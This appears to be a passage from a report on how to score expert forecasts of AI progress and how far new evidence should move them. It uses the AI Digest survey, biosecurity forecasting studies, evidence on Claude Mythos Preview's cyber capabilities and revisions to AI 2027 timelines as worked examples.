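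Some platforms try to adjust for difficulty by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that if these adjusted scores are added up over many questions, a person who knows nothing about a question gains by copying the crowd's average. If three others say 20%, 40% and 90%, their Brier scores average 0.337 whether or not the event happens. Copying their mean of 50% gives 0.25 either way, an improvement of almost 0.09. An organiser can prevent this by scoring the private first estimates that the IDEA protocol collects.

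Properness also has limits when rewards are in money. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that honesty is the best strategy only for people who care about their average reward, not how much it varies. A cautious expert might move her answers towards 50% to avoid a very bad result.

### Scoring quantities and ranges

When the forecast is of a quantity, experts usually give quantiles. Someone's 90th percentile is the value that they think the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below, and their median is their 50th percentile. The pinball score, also called the quantile score, gives each quantile a penalty. For a quantile at level *t*, with forecast *x* and outcome *y*:

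- if the outcome is above the forecast, the loss is *t* × (*y* − *x*)
- if the outcome is below the forecast, the loss is (1 − *t*) × (*x* − *y*)

For a median, *t* is 0.5, so the loss is half the distance. AI Digest's median forecast for Cybench was 62% and the outcome was 82%, so the loss was 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.

This rule is proper because the two penalties balance at the true percentile. Raising a stated 90th percentile by one point lowers the penalty by 0.9 if the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.1 if the outcome is lower. If the outcome really has a 10% chance of being higher, the expected decrease is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the expected increase is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the forecast. From any other starting point, the forecaster does better by moving towards the true 90th percentile. The same reasoning applies to every *t*.

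A narrow range scores better than a wide one only if the outcome falls in or near it. Two invented forecasters, Kofi and Lena, both give a median of 62% for Cybench, but Kofi's 10th and 90th percentiles are 45% and 75%, while Lena's are 30% and 90%. With an outcome of 82%, Kofi loses 3.7 + 10 + 6.3 = 20 points and Lena loses 5.2 + 10 + 0.8 = 16. If the outcome had been 64%, Kofi would have lost 4 and Lena 7.

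Pinball loss is measured in the units of the question, so an organiser can't add a loss in percentage points to one in billions of dollars. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue or financial losses, scoring the logarithm of the estimate is often better. A forecast that is half the true figure then gets the same penalty whether the figure is $2 million or $2 billion.

The organiser can also test calibration by counting how many of a forecaster's ranges contain the outcome. About 80% of the 80% ranges should. If only five out of ten do, there is reason to doubt the forecaster's calibration, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 3% of the time. Six out of ten is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated person would get six or fewer about 12% of the time. With 50 questions, they would have a hit rate of 60% or lower only about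 once in a thousand times. The organiser should also note whether missed outcomes fall above or below the ranges, because ranges that are all too low need a different correction from ranges that are too narrow.

Counting alone is easy to cheat. An expert could reach exactly 80% by giving eight extremely wide ranges and two extremely narrow ones. The pinball score would penalize both kinds of range, so the two measures work best together.

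### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest asked 421 respondents for forecasts on five benchmarks, four of OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and every question was optional. AI Digest recruited mostly through its own newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had worked on or studied AI, and four-fifths of those had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents were therefore neither cybersecurity experts nor typical of people who work on AI.

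| Question | Figure at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
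| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

Most of the benchmark medians were close. RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the FrontierMath figure pools answers that were too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model with answers that were too high afterwards. SWE-bench Verified came in 7 points below the forecast. Epoch AI also called OSWorld "fairly close", but it wrote that before correcting the outcome upwards, which left the median nearly 13 points too low. (The share of OSWorld ranges that contained the outcome may also rest on the old figure.)

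Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. After reading explanations written by a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI's author suggested two causes. Some people had pointed out that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others had overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to publish high scores on a hacking test. Both causes are guesses, and the outdated starting figure of 35% probably contributed too. An organiser could address the second by asking separately whether anyone will publish a score and what the score will be if someone does.

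Respondents knew roughly how uncertain they were about benchmark scores but were overconfident about revenue and public concern, a pattern that shows up in their ranges but not in their medians. If we convert the published percentages back into counts, 557 of the 684 benchmark ranges (81%) contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration, compared with 145 of the 222 ranges for revenue and public concern (65%). This comparison rests on only seven outcomes, however many ranges people gave. Only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

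On OpenAI's ratings, the median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy. Both happened, so the forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.12, an average of 0.14. The question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had a median forecast of 30%, but its outcome is disputed, and the panel's apparent skill depends on it. If it counts as "Yes", it scores 0.49 and the average over the three questions rises to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

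### Why a few outcomes can't rank forecasters

Chance affects the survey's leaderboard too much for the organiser to use it to choose the next panel, even when the questions are independent. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. After ten questions, the better forecaster has the lower Brier score only 65% of the time. The organiser needs about 230 questions for a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

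Questions about AI also aren't independent. If a new training method makes models better at everything, scores on hacking, coding and mathematics all rise in the same year, and anyone who gave high forecasts for all three does well on all of them. Binksmith and colleagues found that respondents' answers to most of the questions were positively correlated, so many people in the survey gave high forecasts across the board, and many gave low ones.

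A standard formula gives the cost of this. If a forecaster's luck on any two questions has a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten questions with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent questions, and a thousand provide as much as just under 2. Adding more benchmarks from the same year therefore hardly helps. Adding questions that depend on different things, such as criminals' habits or hospitals' defences, helps much more, as does spreading questions over several years.

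On the survey's benchmark questions, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and people who expected them later scored +0.059 (higher is better). Epoch AI reports that two equally good groups would differ by at least this much 39% of the time. Even this calculation treats the respondents as independent evidence, although they were all scored on the same five outcomes.

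Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th of 413. According to AI Futures Project, he and two colleagues did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had expected more progress than occurred. They would probably have ranked lower if hacking scores had fallen short instead. How AI Digest's respondents compare with a small crowd on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* also depends on the question. Eight Metaculus forecasters gave 85% to the cybersecurity rating, for a Brier score of 0.02 against 0.16 for AI Digest's respondents. On FrontierMath, 15 Metaculus forecasters expected 65.7%, which was 25 points too high, while AI Digest's respondents were less than a point off.

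Comparing forecasters with a simple rule is often more informative than ranking them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits simple rules. Still, adding a trend line to the panel as if it were another expert has no downside for an organiser.

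### Do forecasters generally underestimate AI?

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in biology as well as on Cybench. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

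The panel may have been partly wrong about the present as well as the future. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that, after seeing how much importance the panel attached to the test, the researchers measured how virologists do on it. The panellists therefore probably had no score from a human team to compare with the models' scores.

The mistake also affected the study's main result. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Quoting 0.3% as the experts' view after April 2025 was misleading, because they had given that figure when they thought AI was years away from matching the top team. A cyber panel's forecasts could easily mislead readers in the same way, so an organiser should recheck every condition before publishing.

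Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly all underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest out, AI experts were somewhat closer, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, as measured by the research group METR, by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium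 Prize problems in September 2026.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people on the same panel expected, but models reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Both groups were forecasting the same benchmark, and the accurate group was mostly people who expected human-level machines soon.

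A review in October of forecasts for December is also biased towards finding underestimates. By then a forecast can already have turned out too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. For example, Todd thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may be too high, but the review couldn't yet count it as a miss.

Other forecasts have erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace it described, which they later revised to about 75%. But Todd notes that the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. AI Digest's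 respondents expected public concern about technology to reach three times its actual level. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the AI results that occurred on four benchmarks an average chance of 10%, and experts gave them 25%, but both groups expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

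The most useful counterexample for cyber forecasting is a trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks, some using the internet alone and others using AI models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would succeed at all three tasks, against 12% of the other group. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two groups were of similar size, only four or five people in each succeeded, but that is still far too few to be consistent with the 27% forecast for the group with AI.

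Forecasters in this field made opposite mistakes in the same year. They expected AI to take much longer than it did to do well on the troubleshooting test, but they overestimated how much it would already help beginners with lab work in this trial. Virologists were the least accurate on the trial, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI, compared with 16% for superforecasters. That doesn't prove superforecasters are better judges of uplift. They also gave low forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2022 and were less accurate than experts, so their result here may only reflect a tendency to expect little change.

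Forecasts have mostly been too low for test scores and for quantities that compound, such as revenue or the number of recorded software flaws. The number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed FIRST's projection for the year well before the year ended. Forecasters have overestimated practical help to novices and public reaction, though the evidence comes from fewer cases. The record therefore doesn't show a general bias towards underestimation. An organiser who asks when a model will reach a given hacking score has some reason to shift a typical panel's answer towards an earlier date. Applying the same correction to a forecast of damage to hospitals would be a mistake, because almost nobody has yet scored forecasts of damage from AI-enabled attacks.

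### Predicting another panel

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It is not always possible to wait for a forecast to resolve, and some questions, such as what would have happened under a different policy, can never be answered. Lehmann reviewed over 25 methods of rewarding honest answers in such cases. He concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet for policy or business, and that nobody should use them where a proper score against the truth is available.

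Reciprocal scoring is among the simplest scoring methods. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two teams that have no contact, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize. If the other team is skilled and trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

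The method did well in its main test. Lehmann reports that 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts each. Some were not scored for accuracy, some were scored against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, and some were scored on how well they predicted superforecasters' forecasts. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. But the superforecasters were themselves scored against the truth, and participants had good reason to think the superforecasters knew more than they did. Two equally knowledgeable teams predicting each other might behave differently. In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and their medians were similar. Nobody could check those estimates against an outcome, so the agreement is better evidence that the method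 is practical than that it is accurate.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail. If forecasters all expect each other to do a quick web search and report the first number they find, they can win the prize by doing the same. Karger and colleagues argue that this breaks down if the teams know that at least one member always works hard. Knowledge that only one person has is a harder problem, because using it moves that person's forecast away from the other team's median. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). This works for an obscure article, but not for a classified report or an incident-response company's private files, which the other team has no chance of finding. An official who knows about a secret attack would therefore score better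 by leaving it out of the forecast.

Most importantly, the score can't detect a mistake that both teams make. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance, but both teams have a median forecast of 5% because they read the same reassuring report. A forecaster who says 5% gets a perfect score, and one who correctly says 30% gets a penalty of 0.0625. If the Forecasting Research Institute had split its biology panel in two and used this method, both halves would presumably have earned good scores for saying "after 2030".

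Repeated play makes it easier to exploit rewards for agreement. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann describes, people paid to match one another in a simple game soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while a comparison group on flat pay told the truth more often. The task took no effort, which favours flat pay, but an organiser who uses reciprocal scoring every month with the same people should still watch for such coordination.

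### Bayesian truth serum

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. People earn points for predicting the shares well. They also earn points if their own answer is more common than the panel predicted. This second score is usually the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the average predicted share.

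For example, an organiser asks 50 experts whether AI has already let a criminal group carry out an attack it could not otherwise have managed. Twenty (40%) say yes, but the panel had predicted 20% on average. Each expert who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69, and each who said no scores ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29. The theory is that people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so they expect their view to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts. Stating that view honestly then gives them the best expected score.

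This method rewards an answer for being more common than the panel predicted, whether or not it is true. If half of a panel privately believes an exaggerated sales claim, and each believer thinks few others do, the method rewards them for giving the exaggerated answer. It also needs fixed answer categories and, in its original form, a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions. Lehmann points out that data sets often show people starting from very different assumptions.

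Most experiments on this method haven't really tested the scoring. Researchers usually don't explain the formula and just tell participants that honesty will earn them the most. Saying this has a clear effect on its own. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when nothing was at stake, and gave 44% when the donation was real. The figure was 47% among people who had been told that honesty paid. But the statement may be false, since it holds only if everyone else is honest and the method's assumptions are right. Experts who found that out might stop trusting the organiser.

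### Coherence checks and linked questions

Coherence checks identify answers that can't all be right. If an expert gives a 30% chance of a certain attack by the end of 2027 and 25% by the end of 2028, at least one figure is wrong, because any attack by the end of 2027 also counts as one by the end of 2028. Conditional forecasts allow a stronger check. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that a trial will find large uplift, a 20% chance of a serious attack if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Those figures imply an overall chance of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. If she gave 3% when asked for the overall chance directly, her answers are inconsistent and she should reconsider at least one of them.

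A form can run these checks automatically while the expert is still answering. Researchers have also considered whether coherence can identify good forecasters in advance. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes a pilot in which 170 people took cognitive tests, including one on coherence, and then each made 15 forecasts that the researchers could score. But an expert's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. An expert who says 2% for 2027 and 3% for 2028 passes the checks, even if the real chances are 20% and 30%. A panel can also pass every check while sharing a false assumption, such as that criminals won't get access to the best models.

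Linked short-term questions bring in some outside evidence. The organiser chooses a question that will be answered soon and bears on the long-term one, then asks forecasters to predict the answer and to say in advance how each possible result would change their long-term forecast. Parry and colleagues did this with the laboratory trial. Respondents predicted its results, estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and said how that estimate would change under different success rates in a later trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of people with AI succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did.

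This approach rewards accuracy on the near question and makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards. But the link between the two questions is still a matter of opinion. If the whole panel wrongly believes that a lack of laboratory skill holds attackers back, a correct forecast of the trial will make a bad forecast of outbreaks look better than it is. Skill on near questions also doesn't reliably identify who is right about distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

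Lehmann mentions another option that keeps a proper score, which is to check only some of the questions. Forecasters still do best by being honest, provided that each question has a fixed chance of being chosen. An organiser who can afford one uplift trial could therefore publish designs for ten, collect forecasts for each, and then draw lots to decide which one to run. Nobody could do well by guessing what the other experts would say, and a shared error about the chosen trial would show up in everyone's score. The draw has to be random, because if the organiser picks the trial that looks most alarming, experts have less reason to think hard about the other nine. The method also works only for outcomes that a trial can measure, so forecasts of damage still can't be scored until real attacks happen.

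## How far new evidence should move an expert

Governments and companies usually have to act on a forecast long before anyone can score it. In the meantime, experts have to decide how much to revise their forecasts as new test results and incident reports arrive. An organiser can use Bayes' rule to judge whether the experts have revised them by a sensible amount.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. When new evidence comes in:

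new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI now lets moderately skilled hackers write exploits that previously only states could write. She then sees a test result that she thinks had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying her starting odds of 1/9 by 6 gives new odds of 6/9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40%.

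Experts can easily forget to ask how likely a result would be if the claim were false. A result that is 90% likely if the claim is true is weak evidence if it is 75% likely anyway. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so a 10% forecast should rise to 12%. The new forecast also depends on the starting probability. A ratio of 6 takes a 1% forecast to about 6% and a 50% forecast to 86%, so two experts can agree about the new evidence and still end up far apart. The organiser can tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about their starting probabilities by asking for the likelihood ratio as well as the new probability.

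### When evidence is weaker than it looks

If a second report of the same finding describes an unrelated test with the same ratio, the expert should multiply her odds by 6 again, which takes her from 40% to 80%. If it only repeats the first test's numbers, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 40%. A new test by the same team falls in between, because a fault in the team's methods would probably affect both results. Given the first result, she might expect a second success 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The ratio is then 1.5, and she should move to 50%.

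Evidence is also weaker when a developer chooses what to publish. Suppose a company runs five independent tests like the first one and publishes only the most impressive result. The chance that at least one test succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if it is false. The ratio of these chances is 2.4, compared with 6 for a single test, so the published result should raise the expert's probability from 10% to 21% instead of 40%. She can't make this correction unless she knows how many tests the company ran, so developers would help forecasters by listing their tests before running them.

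Who ran the test also matters. The expert's claim is about moderately skilled hackers, but suppose the result came from a team of specialists with a large computing budget. That team might have a 90% chance of success if the claim is true and a 45% chance even if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so she should move to 18%. The same result could still be strong evidence about what a state could do with the model.

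### The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations. Stronger models have followed, but the public evidence on this one is unusually detailed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could turn already-patched flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

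Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so the likelihood ratio for "Mythos Preview is better than its predecessor at this task" is enormous. The ratio is much smaller for the claim that matters in the worm survey, that a model like this would enable a quarter of lone professional hackers to write elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti point out that Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. They also note that none of the exploits Anthropic has described for Mythos Preview meets all four of their criteria for an elite exploit. The closest affects software that runs on far fewer than the required 10 million systems.

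All three discounts above apply here. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presented more results on the same ability in May, but all five researchers had also worked on the April report, so the May paper does not independently confirm the earlier results.

Anthropic also chose what to publish, partly because over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published digital fingerprints of some of the undisclosed reports. Once the flaws are fixed, outsiders can check that those reports existed in April and that nobody has altered them. But the fingerprints don't show whether the published examples are typical.

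Halstead and Righetti caution that the results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, which partly answers this concern. But this is an anecdote, not a success rate, and those engineers worked alongside the people who had built the testing tools. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the value of such models may depend on how well people direct them and check their work. Cost is less of an obstacle than "very large" suggests. Anthropic's search of one operating system took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, about twice what a lone professional in the worm survey can spend on an operation.

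Outside evidence supports the claim of a jump in exploitation. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" over earlier ones, with the clearest improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests, including one of Anthropic's own, so the index is only partly independent of the developer.

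Epoch AI also found a reason why some people had thought the two models were about equal. Some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Before experts argue about how far a result should move them, the organiser should check that they are discussing the same version of the model.

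The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending, so the rise is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, also used the model, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. That is weak evidence against an improvement, because earlier AI tools had already searched the code and may have left little to find. Epoch AI concludes that the gain on a fixed budget is uncertain, although the model seems to raise fewer false alarms.

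It is also unclear whether progress has sped up for good. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Those rates mean growth of 2.8 and 5.9 times a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Either a lasting acceleration or a one-time jump would have produced high scores in the spring, so we can't tell from those scores which it was. The next few models will be better evidence, because only a lasting acceleration would keep them on the steeper path.

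Test results also can't show whether criminals can get a model this good. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. He thinks the agencies believe they can no longer keep such abilities away from attackers. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as UK AISI has estimated, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Matching it might take longer if it was well ahead of the trend.

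### Dates for Elite Exploit Uplift

The worm survey asked respondents when AI would achieve Elite Exploit Uplift. The summary of Halstead and Righetti's report gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but the body gives 2032 and 2030. They don't explain the difference, so anyone quoting a date should say which part of the report it comes from. They write that both forecasts "now appear conservative", meaning too late, but they did not ask the respondents again after Mythos Preview.

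How much earlier an expert should move their forecast dates depends on how surprising the jump was under each possible date. For example, a hypothetical expert might have a median of the end of 2031.

| When the uplift arrives | Probability before | Chance of seeing such a jump by April 2026 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 15% | 60% | 9% | 37.5% |
| 2028–29 | 15% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
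| 2030–31 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 2032 or later | 50% | 10% | 5% | 21% |

The products add up to 24%, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The expert's median moves three years earlier, to the end of 2028. But if she thinks the jump was nearly as likely under late dates as under early ones, with chances of 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%, her median moves only to late 2030. So two experts could agree that the old dates were conservative and still disagree by about two years on the new median.

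Experts can also disagree about what the definition requires. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has achieved Elite Exploit Uplift, because nobody has released a version of Mythos to the public without strong safeguards. They find it hard to rule out that such a version would qualify. But their wording defines Elite Exploit Uplift by what a trial finds when hackers have access to frontier AI, so it shouldn't matter whether the model is public. Respondents who thought the model had to be public would probably have given later dates.

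### Why a forecaster cannot expect to move in a known direction

Before seeing the test result in the first example, the expert could have worked out what she would believe with or without it. The chance of the result was 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. If it appeared, she would move to 40%. If it didn't, she would move to 4.7%, because its absence is also evidence. Her average forecast would be 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4.7% = 10%, the same as her starting forecast.

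This is true of any evidence. If an expert says 10% today but expects, on average, to say 20% after the next model comes out, she already believes 20% and should say so. Rises and falls need not be equally likely. In the example, there was an 85% chance of a small fall and a 15% chance of a large rise.

Forecasts of dates often drift later for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't already happened. The median date is always about six and a half years away, so each year that passes without the event moves it a year later. The forecast has a 90% chance of moving later next year, and this is rational because the 10% chance that the event happens balances it. A series of later dates is therefore not by itself a sign of bias.

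### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this principle into a test that needs no judgement about what the evidence was worth. They define two quantities:

- movement = the sum of the squared changes in the forecast
- uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast; it is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%

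If a forecaster updates rationally, their beliefs should move, on average, by as much as their uncertainty falls, so forecasters who change their minds a lot should end up more certain.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that two coin tosses will both be heads. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, her forecasts are 25%, 50% and 0%. Movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125, which is more than the 0.1875 fall in uncertainty, even though she did nothing wrong. If the first toss is tails, her forecast drops straight to 0% and movement is 0.0625. Over the four possible sequences of tosses, movement averages 0.1875, which equals the fall in uncertainty.

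The table gives two invented forecasters' monthly answers to a question about whether an AI model will pass a certain hacking test.

| | Forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 30%, 55%, 35%, 60%, 40% | 0.205 | −0.03 |
| Nils | 30%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% | 0.078 | 0.083 |

Mara's movement is 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.25² + 0.2², or 0.205. Despite this movement, she ended slightly less sure than she began, with her uncertainty rising from 0.21 to 0.24. Nils moved about as much as his growing certainty would justify. Mara might be overreacting to each month's news, or she might have had an unusual run of conflicting evidence, as in the coin example. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when the movements in a data set add up to at least 3, which would take about 15 series like Mara's.

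A study of more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others. An organiser with a standing panel could therefore compare each member's movement with the fall in their uncertainty to find those who habitually overreact, and ask them to explain large changes.

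The test misses some errors. Someone who ignores all the evidence and never changes a forecast passes, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero. The test also can't detect a mistake in a change that starts from exactly 50%, because under these definitions movement and the fall in uncertainty are then always equal. Random reporting errors add to movement, so a careless forecaster can look like one who overreacts.

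### The AI 2027 authors' dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, regularly publish their timelines. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), their median dates for AI that can take over coding moved later during 2025, reaching late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland by January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them about a year and a half earlier, to mid 2028 and mid 2030.

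The movement test can't show from the dates alone that the two forecasters were overreacting. Unlike a probability, which must lie between 0% and 100%, a date has no fixed limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster. To test whether a forecaster is rational, an analyst also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. If the forecaster is rational, the squared change in the expected date should equal, on average, the fall in the date's variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

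The size of a reasonable change therefore depends on the forecaster's spread. A change of 1.5 years counts as 2.25 units of movement. If Kokotajlo's standard deviation was three years, his variance was 9, and a fall to 6.75 would leave a standard deviation of 2.6 years. That would be unremarkable. If his standard deviation was only one year, his variance was 1 and couldn't possibly fall by 2.25, so regular changes of that size would suggest overreaction. (These standard deviations are invented, and the published dates are medians, whereas the theorem is about averages.)

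The dates also changed for reasons other than new evidence. Kokotajlo attributed the drift in his dates during 2025 partly to "improved timelines models", so some of it came from a change of method. The milestone also changed. The 2025 dates were for a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. The 2026 update uses an "automated coder", which is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

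Most of the reasons given for the 2026 change concern evidence. Coding tools had become more useful, and METR's data showed that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing faster than the two had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 was also one of the new models in the METR data, so he may have counted it twice, which is justified only if he was impressed by something METR's figures don't measure.

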